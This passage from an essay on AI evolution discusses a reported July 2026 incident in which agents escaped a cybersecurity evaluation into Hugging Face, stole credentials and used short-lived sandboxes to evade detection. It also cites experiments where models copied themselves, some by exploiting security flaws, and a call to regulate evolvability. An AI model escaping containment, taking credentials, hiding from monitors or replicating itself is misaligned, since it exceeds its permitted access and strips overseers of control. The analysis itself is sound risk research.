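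A reader of Boudry's essay raised a harder case, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the reader, the agents stole credentials and used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection, which amounted to self-preservation in practice. The reader argues that an AI needs no malice to do this, only great skill at whatever it is optimizing. The agents broke into real computers, so the incident is hard to dismiss as storytelling. But avoiding detection can be just a way to finish a task, so it doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive or reproduce. If the reader's explanation is right, the agents are more like the evolved program that deleted its answer files than like people who use contraception, because they pursued their target too effectively rather than ignoring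 it.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which current models copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security flaws. For such copies to evolve, they must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many further copies they leave. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment suggests that rewritten instructions can supply enough variation for selection to act on within 25 rounds. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to assess the evolvability of the whole AI system, including the software around the model, as well as how capable or deceptive the model is.
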